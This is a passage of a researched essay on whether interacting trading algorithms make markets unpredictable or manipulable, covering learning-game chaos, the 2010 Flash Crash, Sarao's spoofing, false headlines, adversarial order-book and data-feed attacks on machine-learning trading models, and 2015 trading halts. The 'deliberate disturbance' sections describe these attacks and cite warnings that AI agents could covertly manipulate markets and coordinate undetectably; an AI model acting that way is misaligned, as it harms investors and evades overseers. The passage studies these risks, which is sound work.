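In the example, *L* always stays between about −6 and 11, so after 1,000 nights the average must be within 0.05 points of 60 percent, whatever happens on any single night. Bielawski and colleagues prove that the average also converges when people learn at different speeds. They also show that chaos makes the population worse off on average than stable attendance would.

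### Fifty moves, two players

Traders have far more than two choices, with thousands of shares and strategies open to them. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) therefore gave two players 50 possible moves each. They drew the 5,000 payoffs at random and kept them fixed while the players learned.

Each player gives every move *i* a score *Q*ᵢ, called its attraction, and updates it after each round:

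*Q*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − α)*Q*ᵢ(*t*) + expected payoff of move *i* against the opponent's current strategy

The player then chooses move *i* with probability

*x*ᵢ = e^(β*Q*ᵢ) / Σ e^(β*Q*ₖ)

where the sum runs over all 50 moves. The number α determines how fast players forget. With α = 0.01, a payoff from 69 rounds ago counts half as much as a new one. The number β determines how strongly they favour moves with high scores. Economists who study how people learn in experiments use rules of this kind.

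The ratio β/α matters most. If one move earns one point more than another in every round, the gap between their attractions settles at 1/α, and the player chooses the better move e^(β/α) times as often as the other. This is 1.35 times as often when β/α = 0.3 and 20 times as often when β/α = 3. A player with a high ratio therefore reacts strongly to past results, which changes what the opponent learns, and the opponent's response in turn changes what the player learns.

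The outcome also depends on how far the players' interests conflict, which Galla and Farmer measure by Γ, the correlation between their payoffs. At −1, whatever one player wins the other loses, and at 0 their payoffs are unrelated. When players forgot quickly and Γ was close to −1, their strategies settled down. When they had long memories and Γ was close to 0, their strategies usually cycled or became chaotic. In the most irregular runs, a move could have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² for a long time and then suddenly become one of the most likely choices.

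In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) simulated games with up to five players. As they added players, they had to give each one fewer moves, because a game with *p* players and *N* moves each needs *pN*ᵖ payoffs. They used 50 moves each for two players, 12 for three, 6 for four and 4 for five, which kept every game to about 5,000 payoffs. A game with ten players and ten moves each would need 100 billion.

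For larger games they relied on a calculation that assumes a very large number of moves. When payoffs are unrelated, it places the boundary between stable and unstable learning at

α/β = √(e(*p* − 1))

Learning settles down only if α/β is above 1.65 for two players, 3.3 for five and 16.4 for a hundred. With more players, everyone has to forget faster for this to happen.

Neither study says what percentage of cases are chaotic, and that percentage depends on the range of α/β counted, since the ratio has no upper limit. If only values up to 10 count and Γ lies between −1 and 0, then by the formula about half of the cases are unstable with ten players and all of them are with 38. "Unstable" includes regular cycles, although Sanders and colleagues report that most cases were chaotic. They labelled a simulation run chaotic if it had neither settled nor begun to repeat after 500,000 steps. Some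 of those runs might have settled later, since they also saw long, chaotic-looking stretches end abruptly in a fixed strategy.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to trading. The games have no prices or order books, and their random, fixed payoffs describe a market poorly. The players also know what every move they didn't choose would have earned. Data from experiments with people suggest an α/β of around 0.03, far inside the unstable region for unrelated payoffs, but those experiments used games with few moves. Nobody has measured the ratio for trading programs.

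Galla and Farmer's games only appear to conflict with the minority game, in which short memories cause the trouble, because "memory" has a different meaning in each. In the minority game, a strategy with a short memory looks at only the last few price moves. In Galla and Farmer's games, a long memory means that old results continue to affect a player's choices. A trading program could easily look at only the last few price moves and still be affected by old results.

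When a chaotic system can move in only a few independent directions, an observer can still make some forecasts from data by finding a past moment that resembles the present and seeing what happened next. If each additional direction multiplies the records needed for a close match by ten, two directions need about a hundred records and ten need ten billion. Galla and Farmer therefore conjecture that some games are impossible to learn with any method based on past data. But their players follow fixed rules without randomness, so someone who knew the exact rules and starting scores could still compute the future. Prediction fails because observers lack this exact knowledge, which is a less demanding condition than Bedau's.

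Sanders and colleagues compare their boundary to the Reynolds number, which engineers can use to estimate whether a flow of water will be turbulent, but not where the eddies will be. Similarly, someone who knew α, β, Γ and the number of players could predict that a game would not settle down, but not what moves the players would make.

### Forecasts that people trade on

Unlike a weather forecast, a price forecast can change what it predicts. If enough traders expect a share to rise from $100 to $101 at noon, they will buy it earlier, so the price will already be $101 by noon and won't rise then as predicted. If they expect a crash at three o'clock, they will try to sell before then, which may bring the crash forward or cause one that would not otherwise have happened.

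In *Unstable Price Dynamics as a Result of Information Absorption in Speculative Markets*, Patzelt and Pawelzik (2012) modelled what happens after traders have used up all the predictable price changes. Each agent represents one fixed strategy, a random table like those in the minority game. The price at each step is the total money buyers offer divided by the number of shares sellers offer. Successful agents become richer and trade larger amounts.

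Suppose that after a particular pattern, buyers always offer $1,200 and sellers offer 10 shares, so the price is $120 instead of the usual $100 or so. Agents who sell after this pattern do well, because they can buy the shares back more cheaply later. They grow richer and can offer more shares the next time. Once sellers offer 12 shares, the price is $100 and the predictable jump has disappeared. The agents' trading has stabilised the market, though none of them intended it to.

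Whether the market remains stable depends on where the agents' signals come from. In one experiment, Patzelt and Pawelzik gave 1,024 agents signals drawn at random from 512 possibilities, independently of the price. The price swings shrank to a narrow band and stayed there. In another, the signal was the pattern of the last nine price moves, which also allows 512 possibilities. The average swing shrank again, but the price occasionally made very large jumps.

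The jumps occur because the market adapts only to patterns that come up. In a calm period it keeps repeating a few patterns, and the agents' wealth becomes finely adjusted to them. Once nothing predictable is left, a small overshoot can produce a pattern that hasn't occurred for a long time. The agents' wealth is badly adjusted to this pattern, so buying and selling are far out of balance and the price jumps. The longer a pattern had been absent, the larger the price change tended to be when it returned. Across settings of the model, the markets whose average swings had shrunk the most also had the most extreme jumps relative to those swings.

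Patzelt applies the same principle to people who balance a virtual stick on a screen. They correct its movements so efficiently that the remaining motion is hard to tell from noise, and they occasionally make very large errors.

The model's price changes closely resemble those of the Dow Jones since 1900 in how often extreme changes occur and in how volatile days cluster. This resemblance doesn't favor the model over chaotic learning as an explanation, because the chaotic learning in Galla and Farmer's games also produces clusters of large changes. Patzelt and Pawelzik propose a better test, which is to identify the patterns that precede large price changes in a real market. They also suggest treating one step of the model as a day, so it was not made to explain crashes that last milliseconds.

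### The same grain on two piles

A related idea is self-organised criticality, which the physicists Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld introduced in 1987. It describes systems that move, without outside adjustment, towards a state in which a small push can have an effect of almost any size. The standard example is a sandpile built one grain at a time. Most grains stay where they land, but occasionally one sets off an avalanche.

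A row of five cells is enough to show how this works. Each cell can hold one grain. A cell with two grains topples and passes one to each neighbour, and grains passed beyond the ends of the row are lost. If the row is 1-1-0-1-1 and a grain lands in the middle, it fills the gap and nothing else happens. If the next grain also lands in the middle, the row passes through these states:

1-1-2-1-1 → 1-2-0-2-1 → 2-0-2-0-2 → 0-2-0-2-0 → 1-0-2-0-1 → 1-1-0-1-1

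That one grain caused nine topplings. The two grains were identical and landed in the same place, so studying the grains won't explain the difference in outcome.

In the Nautilus essay *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, Chris Clearfield and James Owen Weatherall apply this to the crash of 6 May 2010. They argue it makes little sense to ask whether Waddell & Reed or Sarao caused it, because the market was already vulnerable and something else could have set off a crash. The fund had earlier made a sale of the same size without a crash, which fits their argument well.

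However, the essay offers an analogy rather than a measurement. The market was fragile that afternoon, but news from Greece had been making traders nervous all day, so it may not have become fragile by itself. Self-organised criticality also usually produces events whose sizes follow a power law, but Johnson and colleagues found that the sizes of the shortest crashes and spikes do not follow one.

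Even in a critical state, anyone who can see all five cells can work out exactly what the next grain will do, but someone who has only a list of past avalanches can't. Outsiders to a market are closer to the second position, because they can see the order book but not the stop orders and programs that will react when the price falls.

### Did order flow give a warning in 2010?

VPIN (the volume-synchronised probability of informed trading), the order-flow measure mentioned earlier, is the best-known attempt to detect a fragile market in time. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) argued in *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"* that VPIN had been unusually high in the hours before the crash of 6 May 2010 and could have served as a warning.

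The idea is that market makers lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do. Such people tend to trade in one direction, so a long imbalance between buying and selling should drive market makers away. To calculate VPIN, one divides trading into buckets of equal volume *V*, typically a fiftieth of an average day's trading. If buyers initiated *B*ᵢ contracts in bucket *i* and sellers initiated *S*ᵢ, then over the last *n* buckets

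VPIN = (1/*n*) × Σ |*B*ᵢ − *S*ᵢ| / *V*

The measure is 0 if buying and selling are equal in every bucket and 1 if all trades in each bucket go the same way. It uses volume instead of clock time so that it updates faster when trading is busy.

*B*ᵢ and *S*ᵢ are hard to measure because public records don't always show who initiated a trade. Easley and his co-authors estimate them from price changes. They count half of a minute's volume as buying if the price stays the same over that minute, 84 percent if it rises by one standard deviation, and 98 percent if it rises by two.

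Andersen and Bondarenko (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, disputed the result. In their calculations, VPIN reached its record high after the crash rather than before it, and it predicted volatility poorly. They attributed what predictive power it had mainly to a mechanical link with the amount of trading.

A simplified calculation shows how such a link can arise. Suppose minute-to-minute price changes are random and normally distributed. If a bucket takes ten minutes to fill, estimated net buying in some minutes mostly cancels net selling in others, and the average imbalance is about 0.15. If trading becomes ten times as busy, the bucket fills in one minute, so nothing cancels and the average imbalance is 0.5. VPIN more than triples even though nobody has become better informed. In a real market, busy minutes also tend to have larger price changes, which raises VPIN further.

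Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara replied that their critics had not tested VPIN as they define it. In *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2014), Andersen and Bondarenko answered that VPIN's behaviour depends heavily on how it is calculated, and that it adds nothing to forecasts that already account for current volume and volatility. That is the more relevant comparison, because anyone can observe volume and volatility without calculating VPIN. The critics seem to have the stronger case, but their finding concerns only VPIN, and another measure might still work.

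Even a much better indicator would raise many false alarms, because crashes are rare. Suppose one day in a thousand has a crash, and an indicator warns on 90 percent of those days and on only 5 percent of the others. Fewer than 2 percent of its warnings would come before a crash. An exchange might still find the warnings useful for responses that cause little disruption, such as closer monitoring, but they would be a poor reason to halt trading.

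### Full records and no single cause

On 15 October 2014, something similar to a flash crash happened in the market for US government bonds, one of the largest and most actively traded in the world. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. in New York, the yield on the ten-year Treasury note (the annual return to someone who buys and holds it) fell by about 0.16 percentage points and rose again. Bond prices move opposite to yields, so the price spiked by roughly 1.4 percent.

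Staff from the Treasury, the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the SEC and the CFTC investigated, with records that identified the participants in both the bond and the futures markets. Disappointing retail sales figures released at 8:30 explained part of the day's movement, but no news explained the twelve minutes. The *Joint Staff Report*, published in July 2015, found thin order books, very heavy trading and a large share of automated trading, but named no single cause.

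Explaining an event afterwards is usually easier than predicting it, so this case suggests how far anyone was from forecasting such events. It is weaker evidence that they are unpredictable in principle. Trading records show what each program did, but not the rules it followed or what it would have done if another program had acted a second later. To find that out, investigators would need the programs themselves and a way to run them together.

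The case fits the claim that such states arise from interaction, since interaction would often appear in the records as many small contributions with no dominant one. But failing to find a cause does not show that there was none.

### What can be forecast

Forecasts of how often large market moves occur are much more reliable than forecasts of when the next one will come, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year but not which ones. If moves of a certain size have occurred twice a year on average and come at random, the probability of at least one in the next year is 86 percent, while the probability for any given trading day is below 1 percent. Because volatile days cluster, the daily probability should be higher after a turbulent day and lower after a calm one.

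Such estimates have to allow for heavy tails: extreme price changes are far more common than they would be under a normal distribution. Under a normal distribution, a daily change of more than five standard deviations would occur about once in 7,000 years. Under a power law with *k* = 3, it is only eight times as rare as a change of more than two and a half standard deviations. Inverso and colleagues count heavy tails among the regularities that recur across markets, so crashes and spikes are part of ordinary market behavior.

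Under one rule for the average effect of large orders, the price moves roughly in proportion to the square root of the order's size, so an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far. The rule can help a fund plan a sale on an ordinary day, but because it describes an average, it doesn't show how far the price will fall when the order book is nearly empty.

Fragile conditions can be observed directly, at least in part. On 6 May 2010 the fund set out to sell E-minis worth about one and a half times all the bids in the book. It could have compared the two amounts without predicting what any other trader would do. New bids normally arrive during a sale, so the comparison wouldn't have proved that a crash was coming, but it would have been a good reason to sell more slowly.

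## Deliberate disturbance: spoofing, false headlines and attacks on trading models

The third claim about interacting algorithms is that a person could disturb them on purpose, choose the outcome and go unnoticed. For example, somebody who wants a crash can compare a sell order with the bids in the order book, as a fund might do to tell when to sell more slowly, and use the comparison to sell faster instead.

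Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, come closest to claiming that a small hidden push can bring about a chosen collective state. They warn that AI agents could "covertly manipulate shared environments, such as markets or social media", and that networks of agents can amplify local perturbations. But they describe their approach as anticipatory, meaning that it covers threats that such systems make possible but few people have yet observed. The claim itself is an inference from models such as the minority game, in which a few added agents can steer the price.

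The claim combines three abilities that a deliberate manipulator usually needs at once: triggering a move by other traders, steering its direction and size, and remaining unnoticed. On 6 May 2010, the mutual fund's sale triggered a crash without being noticed, but the fund did not steer the market. CME Group's pause did steer the market, but it was public.

### Navinder Sarao's sell orders

Navinder Sarao traded E-minis from Hounslow, in west London, as the only employee of his own company. Much of his method was spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel, in order to mislead others about supply or demand. E-mini traders can see how many contracts others want to buy or sell at each of the ten best prices on either side, but not who placed the orders. Many traders and trading programs treat a large surplus of sell orders as a sign that the price is about to fall, and they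 sell. A false surplus can therefore lower the price even if none of the false orders is filled.

The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) describes how Sarao had a commercial trading program modified in 2009. The new version kept several very large sell orders a short distance above the best ask and moved them whenever the price moved, so everyone could see the orders but hardly anyone could fill them. Meanwhile, Sarao sold real contracts and bought them back at a lower price. After cancelling the false orders, he often profited again as the price recovered. The complaint compares his program's orders with other traders' orders on twelve days between 2010 and 2014.

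| | Sarao's program | Other traders |
|---|---|---|
| Average order size | 504 contracts | 7 contracts |
| Large orders cancelled without a trade | over 99 percent | under 49 percent |
| Average number of changes to an order | 161 | less than 1 |

Sarao earned about $6.4 million on those twelve days and about $40 million from all his E-mini trading on more than 800 days. The larger figure includes profits from trades unrelated to false orders. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) settled the CFTC's case, and in it he admitted all the allegations. The order attributes $12.87 million to three spoofing methods and gives no figure for a fourth. He had to repay that sum and pay a penalty of twice as much.

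The order also shows that each manipulation was small. Sarao switched on his main program 3,653 times, for about seven minutes each time, and it displayed false orders worth about $129 million on average. While it ran, the price fell by an average of just over one tick, or about 0.02 percent. The program earned him $9.67 million in total, or about $2,650 per run. That equals a one-tick gain on 212 contracts, at $12.50 per tick for each contract.

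This is evidence of steering, though on a tiny scale. Sarao chose the direction, and other traders' reactions moved the price that way on average. But he also chose when to switch the program on, so the price might have fallen in some of those minutes anyway. His timing might also partly explain why his real trades were at least 1.7 times as profitable per contract while the program was running.

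The method was also risky, because a false order is a real offer until the trader cancels it. Sarao often placed single orders for 2,000 contracts by hand. With the index at 1,170, one such order was worth $117 million. If somebody had filled it and the price had then moved against him by 1 percent, he would have lost as much as the program earned in about 440 uses. In February 2009 he complained to a programmer that he was losing money because other traders kept filling his false orders. Three days earlier he had asked for a way to vary the sizes of his orders so that people wouldn't notice what he was doing.

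Prosecutors first charged Sarao about six years after his scheme began. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, the scheme ran from at least January 2009 to at least April 2014, and the first criminal complaint is dated 11 February 2015. Britain extradited him on 7 November 2016, and two days later he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing.

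### Did Sarao cause the Flash Crash?

The CFTC (2015) alleged that Sarao had contributed to the market conditions that led to the crash of 6 May 2010. His main program ran for more than four hours in total that day, including an unbroken stretch from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. New York time. During that stretch, his false orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders in the visible book. By the end of it, they totaled 3,600 contracts, almost as many as all the bids combined.

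The timing counts against a simple link between Sarao's orders and the crash. He switched off the program at 2:40, and the steep fall began at 2:41. On other days the price usually recovered once his false orders were gone, so cancelling them on 6 May should have helped if they had been holding the price down. The complaint blames the imbalance he created mainly for a 3.61 percent fall before 2:40. His orders could still have contributed to the crash if they had driven away buyers who did not return in time. He also kept placing and cancelling smaller false orders by hand until 2:45.

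Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, tested whether orders like Sarao's move prices. They used every change to the ten best bids and asks in the E-mini, recorded to the millisecond, whereas most earlier studies had used only completed trades. They confirmed that sell orders well above the best ask had piled up in the hour before the crash, but on the days they examined, an imbalance that deep in the book had little or no relationship with later price changes, and any effect was minuscule. They consider the nervous market and Waddell & Reed's sale a sufficient explanation. A news article from UC Santa Cruz (2016), where two of the three worked, reported their view that Sarao was most likely not responsible.

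Their result is an average, so it could hide a strong effect on one unusual afternoon. They acknowledge they can't rule out that some programs monitored the deeper levels of the book and withdrew in response. Sarao's admissions don't settle the matter either, because he knew what he had ordered and why, but had no special knowledge of why other people stopped buying.

Aldrich and his co-authors also argue that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen that his orders would cause it. This argument matters more for the claim about control, and the admitted figures are consistent with it. His program usually moved the price by about one tick, while the E-mini fell by more than 200 ticks in under five minutes. At most, he helped to start a fall that was far too large for him to control.

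### Two false headlines

A false news report can move a market much further than false orders, because it changes many people's opinion of the right price at the same moment.

On 23 April 2013, at 1:07 p.m. in New York, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. The Dow fell by about 1 percent in two minutes. The agency's staff announced that the account had been hacked, and the index recovered within about five minutes. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2020) cites a Washington Post headline that put the temporary loss at $136 billion. A group of Syrian hackers claimed responsibility, but it is unclear whether they wanted to move the market or just to embarrass the agency.

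The second report, on 7 April 2025, raised prices. American shares had lost about a tenth of their value in two days because of President Trump's new tariffs. Shortly after 10 a.m., accounts on the social network X claimed that his economic adviser Kevin Hassett had spoken of a 90-day pause in the tariffs for every country except China, and the television channel CNBC repeated the claim on screen. The S&P 500, which had been down as much as 4.7 percent that morning, jumped to a gain of 3.4 percent. The White House called the report false, and most of the gain disappeared. The episode lasted about half an hour. The index had reached its low earlier in the morning, so the swing of about eight percentage points is an upper limit on the report's effect.

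Nobody is known to have invented the story on purpose. Hassett had answered a question about such a pause in a television interview that morning without confirming it, and someone may have misunderstood his answer.

In both cases, the direction of the move was easy to predict from the wording, but the size was much harder. A report of explosions at the White House sounds more serious than one of a tariff delay, but it moved the market less, because traders in April 2025 had been waiting for news of a delay. Two days after the false tariff report, Trump announced a real 90-day pause for most countries, and the S&P 500 rose by 9.5 percent. The false report had therefore moved the market roughly as much as the same news would have if true.

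These episodes are weak evidence that interaction produces such states, because traders who never reacted to one another could have caused both moves just by believing the same report. Programs that trade on news or follow the price may have made the moves faster or larger, but the trigger came from outside the market.

Both reports were exposed as false, and any such report probably would be, because it has to reach many people to work and some of them will check it. But a manipulator might need people to believe it for only a few minutes, and could hide the profitable trades among millions of others. Researchers have also used simulated markets to test false headlines on language-model agents, which are programs that use a large language model to make decisions.

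### Small orders that mislead a model

Some trading programs use machine-learning models trained on past data to predict the next price change. These models can be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make the model give a wrong answer. The best-known cases are photographs with changes too small for people to notice.

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, examined whether extra orders could mislead a model in the same way. They trained a simple linear model and two kinds of neural network on Nasdaq's order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. The models did not receive the whole book but a single average of the ten best bids and the ten best asks,

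average = Σ *pᵢsᵢ* / Σ *sᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is a price and *sᵢ* the number of shares on offer or in demand at that price. From one minute of this average, each model predicted whether it would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The models were right 34 to 37 percent of the time, barely better than the 33 percent expected from guessing.

An order can change this average without being filled. If the book contains 10,000 shares at an average price of $9.00, a new bid for 100 shares at $8.95 lowers the average by a twentieth of a cent. This changes the model's input but not the market price, because the highest bid and the lowest ask stay the same.

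In the first test, the researchers assumed that an attacker knew the model and the whole minute of data in advance. For Ford, extra orders worth about $24,000, or 0.4 percent of the shares in the book, reduced one neural network's accuracy from 36.6 to 7.2 percent. Random orders worth more than $2 million reduced it by only 3.4 percentage points. The model therefore had a weakness, but a real attacker would not know the next minute of market data in advance.

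In the second, more realistic test, the researchers computed a fixed sequence of orders from past data and added it to later data. They counted only predictions that had been correct and differed from the attacker's target. For Ford, extra orders of about 1 percent of the shares in the book switched between 9.5 and 40.5 percent of these predictions to the target. The attacker did not need to know the victim's model. A sequence designed against the linear model misled that model 9.5 percent of the time and one of the neural networks 31.2 percent of the time.

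The attack hardly worked on Nvidia, reducing accuracy by at most 8.1 percentage points even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. Nvidia shares cost about $180, compared with $9 for Ford, and far fewer of them changed hands. Because this order book doesn't accept orders for fractions of a share, the attacker couldn't make small, cheap adjustments.

Goldblum and colleagues estimated that the attacks in the first test would have cost less than $1 on average, before fees, because few of the extra orders would have been filled and the resulting gains and losses nearly cancelled out. But an attacker would still need enough capital to cover every order, and could lose much more than the average if an order were filled just before a large price move. The researchers also left all other traders' orders as they were in the historical records. In a real market, some of those traders would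 have reacted within milliseconds, which might have strengthened the attack or made it fail.

### False prices in a data feed

Nehemya and colleagues considered an attacker who alters the prices that a broker sends to a trading program instead of manipulating the market itself. The attacker might break into the connection, or the broker might be dishonest or hacked. This requires much more access than placing orders does, but it needs no capital and carries no risk that someone will fill a false order.

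Their three neural networks used 25 minutes of data to predict whether a share's price would be higher or lower five minutes later, and were right about two thirds of the time. The researchers computed one fixed pattern of changes from 120 samples over three days in January 2018 and added it to data from the following six weeks. The changes were about 0.02 percent of the price, or less than four cents for shares costing $141 on average.

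The attack was meant to make the models predict a rise every time. In tests on five shares, they did so in more than 92 percent of cases on average, although the price had risen in only half. Random changes of the same size changed the result by at most two percentage points. If the models would otherwise have predicted a rise in half of the cases, the attack changed about 84 percent of the remaining predictions.

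| | Goldblum and colleagues | Nehemya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The order book | The data one or more programs receive |
| What the attacker needs | A trading account and capital | Control of a data feed |
| Size of the change | About 1 percent of the shares in the book | About 0.02 percent of the price |
| Success of a fixed pattern on later data | 9.5 to 40.5 percent | Over 92 percent on average |
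| What counts as success | A correct prediction switches to the attacker's answer | The prediction is the attacker's answer, changed or not |
| Other traders' reactions | Not simulated | Not simulated |

A pattern designed for one of Nehemya and colleagues' models also worked on the other two, in 93 to 95 percent of cases. All three models used the same code to prepare their data, which the researchers suspect gave them the same weakness, so the result may not apply to trading firms that write their own code. Inexperienced traders who download the same free program might share the weakness, and an outsider could then cause crowding by misleading all of them at once with one pattern.

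The attack was least effective in the week of 2 to 8 February 2018, when share prices fell sharply several times. The researchers had designed the pattern on calm days, and it was harder to make the models predict a rise when the market was falling. A manipulator trying to influence a crash would need the attack to work in such a week.

Nobody traded in either experiment. Nehemya and colleagues suggest that several misled programs could start a cascade that reaches programs without the weakness, but they did not simulate one. An accidental data delay during the crash of 6 May 2010 may hint at how misleading data affects a market. Aldrich and his co-authors found that reports of trades in the exchange-traded fund SPY reached the public data feed increasingly late from about the time the crash began. The recovery started soon after the delay had reached 90 seconds and the feed began to label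 the late reports as delayed. They could not tell whether the old prices had frightened traders away or were just a side effect of heavy trading.

### Steering without a long forecast

Chaotic systems, which Hammond and colleagues call inherently unpredictable, are easy to disturb but hard to steer toward a chosen outcome. In the earlier bar example, one extra visitor per thousand changed whether the bar was full or almost empty 19 nights later. Anyone could have brought the extra visitor, but only someone who knew the rule and the attendance exactly could have predicted the result.

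But a manipulator who can keep intervening needs much less foresight. Suppose attendance in the same model is 60.2 percent, just above its balance point of 60 percent. If nobody interferes, it will be 59.0 percent the next night, then 64.9, then 35.3. If the manipulator brings in one extra visitor per hundred on the next night, attendance returns to 60.0 percent, and the manipulator can make another small correction whenever it drifts again. The manipulator only needs to forecast one night ahead, even though attendance three weeks ahead remains unpredictable.

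It works only near 60 percent. Deviations there grow about fivefold each night, so someone who can bring in or keep away only one visitor per hundred has to act while the deviation is at most about 0.2 points. They also have to know the rule, and the other visitors must not notice and adapt.

Sarao's program worked over similarly short periods. It moved his orders within about half a second of a price change, and he usually ran it for only a few minutes. He had to predict how other traders would respond to large sell orders, but not where the market would be in an hour. The attacks on machine-learning models require even less forecasting, because the attacker can prepare a fixed pattern without predicting the market at all, as long as the models' reaction to it is predictable.

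A market can be unpredictable over an hour and still react fairly regularly to a particular push, so the claim that nobody can predict such states is largely compatible with the claim that someone could control them. But that regularity is most likely to fail during a crash, when market makers withdraw, stop orders trigger sales, and a push that moved the price by one tick in the morning may move it by fifty. Neither Sarao's record nor the experiments shows that anyone can choose how far a crash will go.

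A manipulator who could trigger a large price move might profit without controlling its direction, because some options pay off if the price moves far enough either way.

### What surveillance can find

Other traders see only the total number of contracts at each price, but exchanges and regulators can link every order to an account. They can search for accounts that cancel nearly all of their large orders on one side of the book while trading on the other. If an ordinary trader cancels 49 percent of large orders and decides independently each time, the chance of cancelling 20 in a row is about one in 1.6 million. Only 90 of the 19,888 orders that Sarao's main program placed were even partly filled.

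In practice, the decisions are not independent. A market maker may legally cancel hundreds of orders within a second because the price has moved. Investigators can use statistics of this kind to decide where to look, but American law defines spoofing by the intention to cancel an order before anyone can fill it, and order records don't show intent. In Sarao's case the evidence included his emails, and in one he told a programmer that he wanted to "spoof" the market down.

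The investigation may not have started with surveillance. Hagens Berman, a law firm with an interest in claiming credit, says that a whistleblower it represented prompted both the civil and the criminal case. If that is right, years of extraordinary order records did not lead to charges until somebody pointed them out.

A manipulator more careful than Sarao would be harder to find. His false orders sometimes made up 40 percent of the sell side, while those in Goldblum and colleagues' second test came to about 1 percent of the book. The researchers note that their optimisation program independently arrived at patterns much like spoofing, and that these might be less noticeable than patterns people design. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues write that AI agents may be able to coordinate in ways that an observer could not tell from innocent behaviour, even by reading all their messages.

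Altered data feeds are a different problem, because the exchange's own records remain correct. Nehemya and colleagues tried two programs for detecting altered data. One failed to find it, and the other raised too many false alarms. This was a weak test, since the researchers had trained both programs on a small data set with only about a dozen altered samples. Retraining the trading models on altered data reduced the attack's success from over 90 to around 70 percent, but it also lowered the models' accuracy on normal data from almost 70 to just under 60 percent. Comparing prices from several brokers would be simpler. It costs money, and small differences between feeds are normal, but regulators could do it after a suspicious event without having to hurry.

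Surveillance is best at finding people who do the same thing many times. Sarao earned so little from each use of his program that he had to use it thousands of times, and the pattern gave him away. No one is known to have triggered a single crash for one large profit, but a successful attempt would probably go undetected. It would leave only a few orders, which might look like anyone else's, and investigators might find no single cause, as in the Treasury market in October 2014.

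## 24 August 2015: when the safeguards joined the feedback

On the morning of 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading in individual securities 1,278 times. Regulators and exchanges had introduced such halts after the crash of 6 May 2010 to keep prices from collapsing. But most of the halts that morning came while prices were rising again, and many slowed the recovery. The software that declares a halt responds to prices, so it is also an agent in the market and can become part of a feedback loop.

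### Price bands and halts

The first new safeguard after 2010 paused trading in a share after a very large price move. In April 2013 the exchanges began to replace it with limit up-limit down (LULD), which also prevents trades outside a band of prices. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019), which made LULD permanent, describes this history.

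According to the LULD Plan's website, a computer averages the prices of all trades in a share over the last five minutes to get a reference price. It replaces the old reference price only after 30 seconds, and only if the new one differs by at least 1 percent. The band extends 5 percent above and below the reference price for most shares in large companies and some exchange-traded funds, and 10 percent for most others. In 2015 all bands were twice as wide during the first 15 and last 25 minutes of the day.

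A large company's share with a reference price of $25.00 therefore has a band from $23.75 to $26.25. If the price falls until the lowest ask is $23.75, traders have 15 seconds to buy or cancel everything on offer at that price. If they do, trading continues. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the share halts trading in it everywhere for five minutes, and can extend the halt. The same happens in reverse if the highest bid reaches $26.25.

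The trigger is an ask at the lower band, so a lack of bids alone does not cause an automatic halt. If market makers withdraw and the best bid drops to $23.50, below the band, while the lowest ask stays at $24.50, nobody can sell at the bid, but trading halts only if the listing exchange declares a halt, which it can do if trading looks abnormal. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts more than a million cases in which one side's best price was outside the band like this, some lasting much of the day.

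A separate, market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous day's close.

### A 5 percent fall that should have been 8

SEC Chair Mary Jo White told an advisory committee that share prices had been falling in the United States and abroad before that Monday, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*. The most detailed account of the morning is *Equity Market Volatility*, a research note by SEC staff. Hedge Fund Alpha reproduces its opening pages under the same title. Before shares opened, the E-mini fell 5 percent, the most allowed at that hour, and trading in it stopped from 9:25 to 9:30. SPY, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2 percent below Friday's close, was down 7.8 percent by 9:35 and had risen past its opening price by 9:40. It closed down 4.2 percent. Most of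 the day's loss therefore lasted and may well have been a response to news, so only the extra fall after the opening looks like a flash crash.

Many individual prices fell much further. Between 9:30 and 9:45, more than a fifth of the companies in the S&P 500 reached lows at least 10 percent below Friday's close. At some point during the day, 21 of the 41 largest companies fell that far, compared with 30 percent of more than 4,000 others. Trading in exchange-traded funds in the first minutes was generally more than five times as heavy as usual for that time of day, while their order books held less than a tenth of the usual bids and asks near the current price. The ratio of trading to displayed orders was more than fifty times its normal level.

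The price bands did little to protect shares in the biggest companies. Six of the 41 largest fell more than 20 percent soon after they opened, and only one triggered a halt. The day's first band is based on the opening price, not the previous close. A share that opened 12 percent down could fall another 10 percent without leaving its doubled band, for a total loss of 20.8 percent.

The market-wide brake did not trigger, because the official index fell by only 5.2 percent. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opens trading in its shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38 percent of its S&P 500 companies. The index used Friday's prices for the others, although they were already trading elsewhere at much lower prices. If every share falls by 8 percent but a third of the index by value is still counted at the old price, the index falls by only 5.3 percent. At current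 prices, the shares that SPY held had lost 8 percent, which would have been enough for a market-wide halt.

### Funds that cost less than their contents

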